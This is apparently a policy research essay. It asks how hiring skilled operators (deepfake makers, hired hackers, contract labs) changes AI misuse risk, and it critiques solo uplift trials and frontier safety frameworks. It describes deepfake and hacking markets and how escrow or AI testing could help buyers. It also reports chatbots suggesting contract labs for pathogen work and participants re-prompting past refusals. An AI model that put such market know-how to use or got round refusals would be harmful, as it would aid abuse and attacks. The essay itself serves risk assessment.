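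A private Telegram room where people already know each other may have an advantage over an open forum, similar to the advantage local moneylenders had over outsiders in Akerlof's example of Indian villages. The moneylenders charged as much as 50% interest while large city banks charged 6% to 10%. A middleman who borrowed from the banks and tried to undercut the moneylenders would probably have lost money, because he didn't know which villagers would repay and would have attracted those who wouldn't.

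MrDeepFakes is the only one of these markets with reasonable data on both buyers and sellers. Most of its requesters posted only once, while a few sellers wrote a large share of the replies. In the sample that Han and colleagues read closely, only 13 of the 263 requests were for several videos or promised more business if the first went well. Of the roughly 1,880 people who had uploaded videos to the site, 657 had posted over 95% of the collection. None of these figures counts completed orders, so the paid work may have been distributed differently.

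For the other markets, researchers lack data on buyers, sellers or both. Ghosh and colleagues have data on Civitai's requesters but not on its winning operators. For Fiverr and hired hacking, researchers have data on the sellers but not on how often a customer returns. Payment records from Telegram's markets show totals but little about buyers or sellers.

There is good evidence from one forum that many people make occasional requests and a few busy operators fill them. The same pattern is plausible on the other forums. An operator learns the software and buys the hardware once, then uses them for every later order. Most requesters want pictures of one person, so they have no reason to learn the software or buy the hardware themselves.

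Busy operators can also specialise. One verified creator on MrDeepFakes told a requester that he specialised in putting today's celebrities into 1970s pornography. A customer with unusual tastes is more likely to find someone who already does such work on a forum with thousands of members than among acquaintances.

Concentration also gives a few sellers influence over the market's rules. Two of the verified creators who sold their services on MrDeepFakes were also staff members and moderators. One moderator who sold deepfakes told buyers that he would have banned a rival for doing such poor work. His criticism may have been accurate, but Herley and Florêncio warn that sellers can profit from attacking a competitor's reputation, and someone who buys only once can't easily tell whom to believe.

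### From political articles to software exploits

For kinds of misuse that researchers have measured less well, the same five features suggest this order, from easiest to hardest to buy: political content, phishing text, forged documents, software exploits and biological weapons. The order of the first three is debatable.

**Political content** is the easiest to buy because the client can check it by reading it, and needs no skill to use it because the operator usually publishes it too. In many countries, paid political writing is legal, although running fake news sites or fake accounts may break other rules. A campaign also needs new material every week, so both sides have a reason to keep dealing honestly.

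This trade is older than generative AI. *The Dark Side of Micro-Task Marketplaces* (2014) describes Fiverr sellers who manipulated social networks and search engines for buyers when the default price of a gig was $5. In a more recent case of influence for hire, Anthropic caught a French advertising agency using Claude.

Clients can judge the articles but not whether the articles changed anyone's mind. Most of the agency's output attracted little visible interest, and a less honest agency could have hidden that by buying fake readers. A client who is paying for persuasion therefore faces the lemons problem again. Buyers may accept this, since ordinary advertisers have much the same difficulty.

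Anthropic caught the French agency because the agency used a hosted model. Current open-weight models can write a passable news article, so agencies have little reason to stay with hosted models if they expect to be caught using them. The French case can't show how many have already switched.

**Phishing text** is just as easy to judge, and so easy to make that hardly anyone needs to commission it. But a phishing attack also requires a fake website, a way to send the messages and a list of addresses. Herley and Florêncio point out that a list loses value each time someone uses it for a similar scam, and the buyer can't tell how often that has happened. A requester with no skills would do better to pay someone to carry out the break-in.

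**Forged documents** are harder to buy because they have to convince someone other than the buyer. A fake passport photo may look perfect to the customer and still fail a bank's checks. But the customer finds out quickly and, if a forgery costs about $20, can try again. Fast results also let a seller build a reputation. Forgers face prosecution, which should keep out some of the hobbyists who make sexual images, but fake identity documents are already on sale in Telegram's escrow markets.

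**Software exploits** are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software, for instance to get into a computer. An expert can test one on a private copy of the software, but an unskilled requester can't test or use one, and couldn't easily tell a rare, valuable exploit from one that no longer works.

A seller who fully demonstrates an exploit may reveal the flaw and leave the buyer with no reason to pay. Buyers have to worry that the seller will supply the same exploit to others, because each additional attack makes it more likely that somebody will notice the flaw and fix it. Exploits therefore suit skilled buyers who deal with the same seller repeatedly, and the typical requester on a deepfake forum is almost the opposite of that.

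### Biological weapons and hired laboratories

Biological weapons are the hardest test of the idea that people can buy whatever skill they lack. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) describes an exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training tried to get chatbots to help them cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested possible pathogens and explained how someone might make them. They also recommended that anyone without the laboratory skills use a shared research facility or a contract research organisation, which does laboratory work for customers.

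The chatbots had in effect told unskilled people to commission the difficult part. The paper concludes that language models will make agents capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible, even to people with little or no training, as soon as scientists credibly identify them. That goes well beyond what the exercise tested, because the students collected advice but didn't find out whether a laboratory would accept such an order or whether the work would succeed. A 2026 model that didn't refuse could give much better advice, but both questions would still be open.

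A sexual deepfake can do harm just by being seen, whereas instructions for a biological weapon do no harm until someone obtains the materials and carries out skilled physical work. Small mistakes can ruin that work, and a person without training may not realise anything has gone wrong.

The other features look no better for the requester. Requesters can't tell whether the file is correct by reading it, so an operator could sell nonsense for years without a customer being able to prove it. An operator who sold a correct file would risk decades in prison for helping a stranger who might be a police officer. New customers would also have no record of satisfied ones to reassure them. By Akerlof's logic, the people most willing to sell such a file would be those who intend to cheat the buyer.

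None of the studies of Civitai, MrDeepFakes, Fiverr, Telegram's escrow markets or the hacking forums reports anyone selling custom AI-made plans for biological weapons. But the researchers weren't looking for such sales, and people in this trade would have good reason to hide them, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such market exists.

A requester could in principle hire a laboratory for the physical skill. But while the operators on MrDeepFakes knew what their customers wanted and agreed to make it, the requester would have to hide the purpose of the work from a legitimate laboratory, whose scientists understand the work much better than the requester does.

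Cloud laboratories, which are automated laboratories that customers control remotely, might make that easier. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), their customers can specify every step of an experiment, whereas customers of older contract firms give only general directions, such as to make a particular molecule. A contract firm's scientists have to understand a job to do it, which gives them a chance to notice something wrong. A cloud laboratory may need less human judgement, but its customers have to give more exact instructions, which an unskilled customer might one day get from an AI system. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes these laboratories as a new kind of business that poses problems for export controls.

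Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare an order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and they can check that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the material. The customer check matters because a vaccine researcher may have a good reason to order something that would be alarming in other hands. Someone with no laboratory, employer or research record should fail it, even if an AI system has written them a flawless order. No deepfake market has a comparable check on requesters.

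The MIT paper recommended verifiable screening of all the DNA that suppliers make and of the DNA that contract firms and cloud laboratories use to engineer organisms. A 2024 American framework covered some of this by counting contract firms and cloud laboratories as suppliers if they made and distributed synthetic DNA as a service (Center for Health Security, 2025).

The White House replaced that framework on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA) using a system that a federal agency has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and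 keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from federal grants for up to five years.

These penalties do little to deter someone who has no grant to lose. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that the policy doesn't cover private companies or individuals. It therefore doesn't directly cover the person most likely to resemble a requester, a private individual with money and no laboratory. Suppliers that serve both covered and uncovered customers may choose to screen everyone, but they don't have to. NTI wants Congress to require screening for all customers, which seems clearly right if the aim is to stop people from buying skills they lack.

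Screening will probably miss some bad orders. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) treats it as one of several imperfect safeguards that together reduce the risk when enough companies and countries adopt them. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes an earlier safeguard, requiring people to pass bank-style identity checks before using AI for biology.

### How escrow and automated tests could change the ranking

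The ranking depends on some outputs staying hard to judge, and they may not. Akerlof described several ways ordinary markets cope with lemons, including guarantees, brand names and licences. Criminals have copied all three. A vendor's deposit on Telegram works as a guarantee, a well-known username works as a brand, and the MrDeepFakes badge was a sort of licence.

Herley and Florêncio wrote about channels where a cheated buyer couldn't get a refund. Telegram's escrow markets offer refunds and have handled billions of dollars, so the lemons problem doesn't ruin every anonymous criminal market. But much of that money came from services such as money laundering, where the customer can count the money that comes back. An escrow agent would find it harder to rule on a dispute over malware.

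The agent wouldn't have to be right very often. In the hacking program example, half the sellers are dishonest and the price is $60. A buyer who makes six purchases spends $360 and can expect three working programs, worth $300, for a loss of $60. If the agent tests the programs, catches one of the three duds and refunds it, the buyer has spent $300 and breaks even. With a slightly better test, buying becomes worthwhile and honest sellers have a reason to return. Dishonest sellers would earn less, so some might leave.

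AI could provide tests of this kind. A coding agent could search a phishing kit for hidden code, or run an exploit against a copy of the software it targets. The buyer would only need to understand a yes or no answer. Akerlof thought that a merchant's most important skill was recognising quality, and AI may make that skill easy to obtain. Malware and exploits would then become easier for unskilled people to buy. But an agent that can test an exploit properly may also be able to write one, in which case the buyer wouldn't need the seller.

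Samples are a less promising way for buyers to judge sellers. They work for deepfakes because a good video of one actress is decent evidence that the operator can make a good video of another. But a working exploit for one program is weak evidence that the seller has one for a different program, and a buyer who gets a sample of the exploit on offer may no longer need to pay for it.

Nobody can test a biological weapon on a laptop, so neither samples nor coding agents would help its buyer much.

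## What uplift studies miss when skill can be hired

Most studies of AI uplift test people working alone. Researchers recruit novices, give half a language model and the other half ordinary internet access, and compare how many finish a task. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so a large enough difference in results is probably due to the model. But neither group can pay someone who already has the skill.

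*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word doesn't specify how a study worked or what quantity it estimated. The usual design estimates how much a model changes a novice's chance of succeeding without another person's help. Someone who wants a deepfake made or an email account broken into cares about the cheapest way to get it done, whoever does the work.

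### Novices attempting cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned a trial from the research institute RAND to see how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking exercises. Half worked without AI, and the other half had AI tools, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

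The exercises included three complete attacks, each a chain of steps. On the easiest, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with a technical background. On the harder ones, almost everyone failed with or without AI. Given the number of participants, most of the differences in completion rates were small enough to be due to chance.

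AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think it came from a mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. Among participants who finished an exercise, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences weren't statistically significant either. The speed figures also leave out everyone who failed, so random assignment no longer ensures that the groups being compared are similar.

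Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times.

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, when better tools were already on sale. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) described how RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can write and run programs by itself. Using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved every one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. Participants in the earlier trial had up to eight hours and mostly failed the harder challenges.

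The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge, and they intervened only when a process got stuck. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do this. That seems fair, although they ran the agent themselves and didn't test it with a new group of novices. The targets were also vulnerable systems that nobody was defending, whereas a real company might notice an intruder and respond.

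A trial of chatbots can't show what happens once people can hand over the whole job. In RAND's trial, a chatbot advised a person who still had to do the work. In the second RAND study, the agent did the work, much as a hired hacker would, but for the price of a takeaway meal.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The largest trial of hands-on biology also used models from 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

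The researchers assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. All participants received safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but no technical instruction. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

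The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did better on some secondary measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

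Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to a language model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest reduction in the chance of success to more than doubling it.

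The researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, but the actual success rate was much lower. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore decent evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence that there was no effect.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. This fits the common view that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and doing. But a later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was also part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went back to the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks in November 2026 with colleagues from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio.

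The researchers looked at the DNA assembly task, where participants had to choose the right pieces from a set before doing any work by hand. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, the original study recorded 56 as having requested the right ones. But many had also requested wrong pieces, and 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method. That left only 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) did. The researchers report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

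Novices with access to models did much better than those without it on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices who used models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists this study's result as a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy among 57 novices.

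It's unclear how much a result like that should change estimates of danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future version of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently thought that much of the risk depended on things the trial didn't measure.

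### Whether participants could pay for help

Participants in the biology trial couldn't hire anyone, because Hong and colleagues wanted to simulate a novice learning laboratory skills without outside help. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email, WhatsApp, Discord and other ways of contacting people. Aguirre and colleagues mention no option to pay for help in their summary of the cyber trial.

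The ban on help from other people makes sense for measuring a model's effect. If participants could email a biologist, some would, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the biologist or the model had helped. But the ban also leaves the control group with less than ordinary internet access, since finding and paying people is one of the main uses of the internet.

The biology trial supplied some things that a person working alone would have had to buy. Participants had free use of a fully equipped laboratory and ready-made DNA pieces, and an outside company sequenced their samples. The researchers acknowledge that this limits comparisons with the real world. Participants were an unusual combination of novices with excellent facilities and no colleagues.

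The mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found show what the ban could hide. An experienced molecular biologist could probably have spotted a wrong choice of DNA pieces from a short message. That help would be easy to get for a harmless project, but a biologist approached about a dangerous one might ask awkward questions or call the police, so such help may not be for sale.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers worried about groups or institutions should also study groups. A requester and an operator are a sort of group, though they may exchange only a few messages. Testing a team of novices wouldn't capture that relationship, because the operator isn't a novice.

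### Doing it alone or buying it

A simple formula shows when the option to buy changes the value of a solo trial. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from any of these studies. Let D be the cost of doing the job alone, including time and equipment. Let P be the operator's price, and T the cost of finding an operator plus the risk the requester takes in each attempt. Let q be the chance that an order produces what the requester wanted. If a failed attempt loses both P and T, the requester's cost is

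cost = min(D, (P + T) / q)

The formula divides by q because a requester who succeeds one time in four will need four attempts on average. It takes the smaller figure because a sensible requester chooses the cheaper route.

Suppose someone wants one custom deepfake video. Making it alone costs $600, of which $350 is for a second-hand graphics card and $250 is the value of the time spent practicing. An operator charges $87.50, the average asking price on MrDeepFakes, and T is $50, so buying costs $137.50 if operators always deliver.

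If a new AI tool makes it twice as easy for a beginner to make the video, D falls to $300. A solo trial would record a big improvement, but the requester would still pay an operator $137.50. If the tool instead lets operators work faster and their price drops to $45, the requester's cost falls to $95, but a solo trial of beginners would not detect this change.

The result changes when operators are unreliable. If only one order in four succeeds, buying costs an average of $137.50/0.25, or $550, per success. Doing the work alone costs only slightly more (D = $600), so a tool that halves D to $300 now saves the requester $250 compared with buying.

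| Situation | Doing it alone | Buying | Requester's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators always deliver | $600 | $137.50 | $137.50 |
| The same, but AI halves D | $300 | $137.50 | $137.50 |
| Operators always deliver, and AI cuts P to $45 | $600 | $95 | $95 |
| One order in four succeeds | $600 | $550 | $550 |
| The same, but AI halves D | $300 | $550 | $300 |

If D is $600, buying is cheaper when q is above about 23% (137.50/600). Requesters on a busy deepfake forum probably exceeded that threshold, but customers of hired hackers may not have, because so many of those services fail to deliver.

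The assumption that customers lose their money on every failed order is pessimistic. If they pay only on delivery, they pay P once and T at each attempt, so buying costs P + T/q. With q at 0.25, this is $87.50 + $200, or $287.50, slightly less than the $300 it costs to do it alone with the new tool. Escrow or payment on delivery can therefore make hired skill competitive even when most operators fail.

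The number of outputs also matters, because someone who has learned to make one video can make the next for very little, while a customer has to pay each time. With reliable operators at $137.50 a video and D at $600, buying is cheaper for up to four videos. If AI halves D, buying is cheaper for up to two. The solo result is therefore more relevant to someone who wants dozens of videos than to the typical MrDeepFakes requester, who posted only once.

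An AI agent that does the whole job can also make the operator unnecessary. If D falls to $20 and an hour's wait, it is below the $50 the requester in this example would spend just finding an operator and taking the risk of asking. Nudification apps have already replaced operators for simple still images, and the second RAND study suggests that agents are replacing them for some basic hacking. In these cases, solo tests are informative again, provided they test the agent and not a chatbot.

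The formula treats everything as money, so it leaves out many other reasons people do or don't hire someone. Some people would never ask a stranger for a sexual deepfake because they would be ashamed or afraid of blackmail. Others would pay extra to avoid a week of reading software guides. T and D can in principle include these factors, but nobody has measured them.

### When solo trials overstate the risk and when they understate it

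Trials that test people working alone can overstate the risk that AI adds, because some people could already have paid someone for the same result. Suppose a trial found that a new image model raised the share of beginners who could make a convincing deepfake from 10% to 60%. The number who could get one would rise less than sixfold, because many of those who couldn't make one themselves could already have ordered it. For them, the model changes the price or convenience of getting one.

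This argument depends on a working market, so it is stronger for sexual deepfakes than for hacking. For biological weapons there is no known market, so q may be close to zero and the cost of buying close to infinite. A solo trial is then a reasonable measure of the route that matters, and the possibility of hiring someone is not a good reason to dismiss the biology results.

Solo trials can also understate the risk because they test novices, while operators may gain more from AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 didn't. AI use was associated with large productivity gains among experienced teams and weaker results among less skilled ones. However, Hack The Box was analysing its own competition, and nobody assigned the teams at random, so those that used AI may have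 differed in other ways.

In RAND's trial, by contrast, novices gained more than technical participants on the easiest attack. Both results may be right, because skilled people have little room to improve on an easy task but may be the only ones who can use the help on a hard one. Customers pay operators mainly for jobs that beginners can't do, so tests on hard tasks would be better evidence about operators' prices.

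Average success rates can also mislead in a commissioning market, where one capable person can serve many customers. In the biology trial, about one person in twenty completed the core tasks, which looks reassuring if everyone has to work alone. If a tool raised the success rate among 100 beginners from 1% to 3%, most trials would be too small to detect the difference. But the number of potential operators would have tripled, and the other 97 people could place orders with them. How much this matters depends on how many of the three would sell their services, which a trial of skill can't measure.

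A similar problem affects tests that use no human participants. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* reports more than 20,000 tests that asked 14 language models for help with romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company bosses. 88.5% of the answers gave little that a fraudster could use directly. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and nearly all of those came from open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards.

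AISI concludes that text models provide limited practical help with fraud. That conclusion fits a person who picks a model at random, but an operator would pick the most useful one and use it for every customer. For a market, the best result among the 14 models matters more than the average. The tests also didn't cover images, audio or video, which fraud vendors advertise as deepfakes.

AI can also affect the other two parts of the cost of buying. An assistant that finds sellers or translates messages would reduce T, and one that helps a customer check the goods would raise q. A solo trial wouldn't detect either change, because neither would make a beginner more skilled.

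### Models that estimate the total risk

Some researchers try to estimate the harm that AI adds across a whole category of attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of this kind, from amateurs who send phishing emails to state spies who steal missile designs. Each model multiplies four numbers:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

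The chance of success is itself calculated by multiplying probabilities, since an attack may have to get through several steps, such as entering a network and then moving between its computers. The researchers first estimated each number for a world without useful AI, using crime data and expert advice. They then estimated how the numbers would change if attackers had unrestricted access to a model that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty.

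Nine cybersecurity experts made the new estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They used the Delphi method, in which experts estimate separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts, because asking real ones would have taken too long. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in late 2025 increased the expected loss. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

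Their approach handles hired skill better than a solo trial because it allows the number of attackers to rise for any reason, including a service becoming cheaper. Two of the scenarios involve purchases. In one, a crew of up to three people buys stolen passwords and uses them to steal data. In the other, a broker steals passwords and sells them.

But the models don't include prices or the attacker's costs. If AI made stolen passwords cheaper, the models would reflect this only if an expert thought of it and raised the estimated number of attackers or attempts. The models could include price by making the number of attackers depend on the cost of an attack. Suppose 200 people would pay $137.50 for a harmful service and 350 would pay $95. Cutting the price from $137.50 to $95 would increase the number of attackers by 75%. If everything else stayed the same, the expected loss would also increase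 by 75%, even though the customers' skill hadn't changed.

The experts in the Delphi study discussed one cost of this kind. Some argued that the hardest part of entering the ransomware business isn't technical. Newcomers usually work as affiliates of an established group, which supplies the malware, and one such group, LockBit, asked affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. A better coding assistant doesn't reduce that deposit. Others thought newcomers could avoid the deposit by reusing old, publicly available ransomware code, though they might then lack a name that victims would take seriously.

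The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that a step would succeed. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human experts' estimates. Hired skill probably affects the number of attackers most, so the estimates that would be most useful here are also the least certain.

Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that criminals who specialise are hard to model. The password broker's work ends with a sale, but most of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses the password. The researchers had to make rough assumptions about how often that happens. They suggest linking the models, so that the output of the broker's model becomes an input to the ransomware model. This would be a sensible way to represent a market and would show where a drop in price spreads to other crimes.

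### What to compare a new model with

An estimate of added risk depends on what people could do without the model. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond that of existing technology such as search engines and hosted models. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) applies the same idea to hacking.

The idea is sound, and it supports counting hired skill as part of the baseline. If a stranger will already make a custom video for $87.50, a new model isn't what made such videos available. An assessor who compares the model only with a search engine would exaggerate its effect.

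But operators may be able to charge $87.50 only because of earlier open software. The argument that open-weight models add little risk because people can hire operators is circular if the operators depend on those models, as most makers of sexual deepfakes seem to. The argument works for the next model released, because the earlier ones are already on people's computers, but not for open-weight image models as a whole.

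Comparing each release only with the market just before it can make a series of releases look harmless. Suppose a custom video costs $1,000 at first, and five releases each cut the price by 25%. Each developer can truthfully report a fairly small change, but after all five the video costs about $237. Assessors could report two comparisons, one with the current market and one with the market before the whole family of models appeared.

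### A trial in which people could buy help

A better trial would let some participants spend money. Researchers could divide people into four groups: AI only, purchases only, both, or neither. Everyone allowed to buy help would receive the same budget, perhaps $200, and keep whatever they didn't spend. If they couldn't keep the remainder, they would have little reason to do any of the work themselves.

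Suppose AI raises the success rate from 10% to 40% among people who work alone, but only from 80% to 85% among people who can buy help. The uplift is 30 points for the first group and 5 points for the second, so a study of only people who work alone would overstate the effect for people who can buy help.

Success rates wouldn't be enough, because AI might make the same result cheaper. The researchers would also need to record what people spent (P), how long they searched (T) and how many orders failed (q). Nobody has yet measured all three in the same market.

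The experiment should include the operators too. Giving AI to only half of them would show whether it makes them faster and whether they pass the savings on to customers. The researchers would have to run several small, separate markets. In a single market, a few good operators with AI could win all the orders, leaving the customers assigned to operators without AI with nobody to hire.

Such a trial would be expensive. It would need about four times as many participants as an ordinary trial to measure the difference between the 30 points and the 5 points as precisely as the ordinary trial measures one effect. For the biology trial, that would mean roughly 600 people attending 39 sessions each, and the original was already too small. A deepfake or hacking exercise that takes an afternoon would be much more realistic.

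The tasks would have to be harmless. Ordering sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent would be unethical, and in England and Wales the request alone would now be a crime. Participants could instead commission a video of a consenting actor in an ordinary scene that is as hard to make as the sexual ones requesters want. For hacking, they could hire security professionals to break into a test network that the researchers own.

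Harmless tasks would make the market look better than it is, however, because respectable freelancers mostly deliver what they promise and their customers don't worry about blackmail or the police. The trial would fairly estimate how AI changes an operator's working time, but it would overestimate q and underestimate T. The paper that argues for studying groups concedes that a truly representative sample is probably impossible for this kind of research, and that must apply even more to criminals who sell their services.

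Researchers could get more realistic figures by buying from real criminals, as in the study of hired hackers, which used invented victims. Repeating those purchases now would be one of the most useful ways to update the evidence. But researchers would be paying criminals, and they would need the companies whose systems the hackers attack to cooperate. They would also have to make sure that no real person became a target.

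In biology, even a harmless version of such a study carries some risk. An ethics board approved the trial by Hong and colleagues, and a separate group of experts in virology, biosecurity and national security considered the dangers of publication before authorising it. A study of which outside services help novices most could show malicious readers which ones to hire. Researchers might have to share those results only with governments and the companies that sell the services, and publish just the overall effect.

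## Threat models that sort attackers by skill

The leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe which model abilities would call for stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these frameworks. Several define danger partly by who a model could help, such as a novice or an expert. A requester who hires an expert is hard to place on that scale, because the intention and the skill belong to different people.

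### Novices and experts in the frameworks

The table gives the operative words from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Developer and risk | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical weapons | Helps "'novice' actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background)" make a known weapon | Can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or make a weapon with no human help |
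| OpenAI, cyberattacks | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Attacks well-defended targets in new ways "given only a high level desired goal", or finds and exploits unknown flaws in many critical systems by itself |
| Anthropic, biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people "with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed for new weapons |

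OpenAI's wording comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which calls the two levels High and Critical. In August, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company was replacing the framework, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a new version by early December. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July.

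Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, lists the framework's misuse risks as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The September 2025 version set the weapons level at the point where a model helps actors with low to medium resources. Resources include money, so that wording describes a requester with cash and no skill better than "novice" does.

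The novices in these frameworks know more than most requesters. Someone with a science degree looks more like a potential operator than a person who posts a photograph on a forum and asks for help. Millions of people have such degrees, so a model that reached the lower level could create many possible sellers as well as attackers.

Anthropic's higher threshold already accounts for hiring. It describes a team with, for example, millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older wording covered assistance to moderately resourced teams that already had expert backing. In the new wording, recruitment is the main obstacle,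 which seems right when there are so few candidates and most would refuse.

OpenAI's framework can also account for prices. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is "net new", meaning that people couldn't already cause the harm "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" with the tools and resources available around 2021. An assessor could reasonably count hired experts among those resources.

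The levels are less exact in practice than their wording suggests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a product that the company treated as High for biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. The frameworks also cover only very large harms. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A sexual deepfake or a stolen email password falls far below that threshold, so evidence from the markets for them can be used to test the reasoning behind the levels, but not to show that a level is set too high or too low.

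### The argument from motive and ability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that people rarely have both the desire and the ability to kill thousands of others. Someone able to release a plague has probably spent years in education and has a career to lose. Amodei fears that AI will give a disturbed loner the abilities of a trained virologist. He mentions exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins, the American biodefence researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001.

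In earlier biosecurity research, Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a biological attack as a chain of steps to compare the danger from the many people with few resources and the few people with a lot. In their model, a successful attacker was likely to be a powerful one, because a weak attacker was unlikely to get through every step. With fewer steps, weak attackers could become the main danger. If some steps were harder than others, the hardest one mostly determined who succeeded.

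This suggests that hired skill is important. Suppose an attack has four steps, and a beginner has a 90% chance of completing each of the first three but only a 1% chance of completing the last. The beginner's chance of completing all four is 0.9³ × 0.01, or about 0.7%. A chatbot that made the first three steps certain would raise it only to 1%. If the beginner instead paid someone who succeeds half the time to do the last step, the chance would be 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 36%.

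### What a market changes

Imagine a country with a million adults, of whom 100 want to carry out a certain kind of attack and 1,000 know how. If motive and ability are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is

1,000,000 × (100 / 1,000,000) × (1,000 / 1,000,000) = 0.1

If skilled people are less likely than others to want the attack, even fewer people have both the skill and the motive. But suppose 1% of the people with the skill, or ten operators, would do the work for money. If the 100 people with the motive can find and pay them, all 100 can order an attack. The operators don't need to hate the people they target. On MrDeepFakes, verified operators offered to make sexual videos of private people they had never met, and apparently saw the requests as ordinary orders.

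The 1% figure is invented, and the true share must fall as the harm gets worse. A person who would fake a nude picture for $20 may refuse to help with a murder, or with a plague that could kill them too. A requester might hide a job's purpose by splitting it into innocent-looking pieces, but that takes the sort of knowledge requesters lack.

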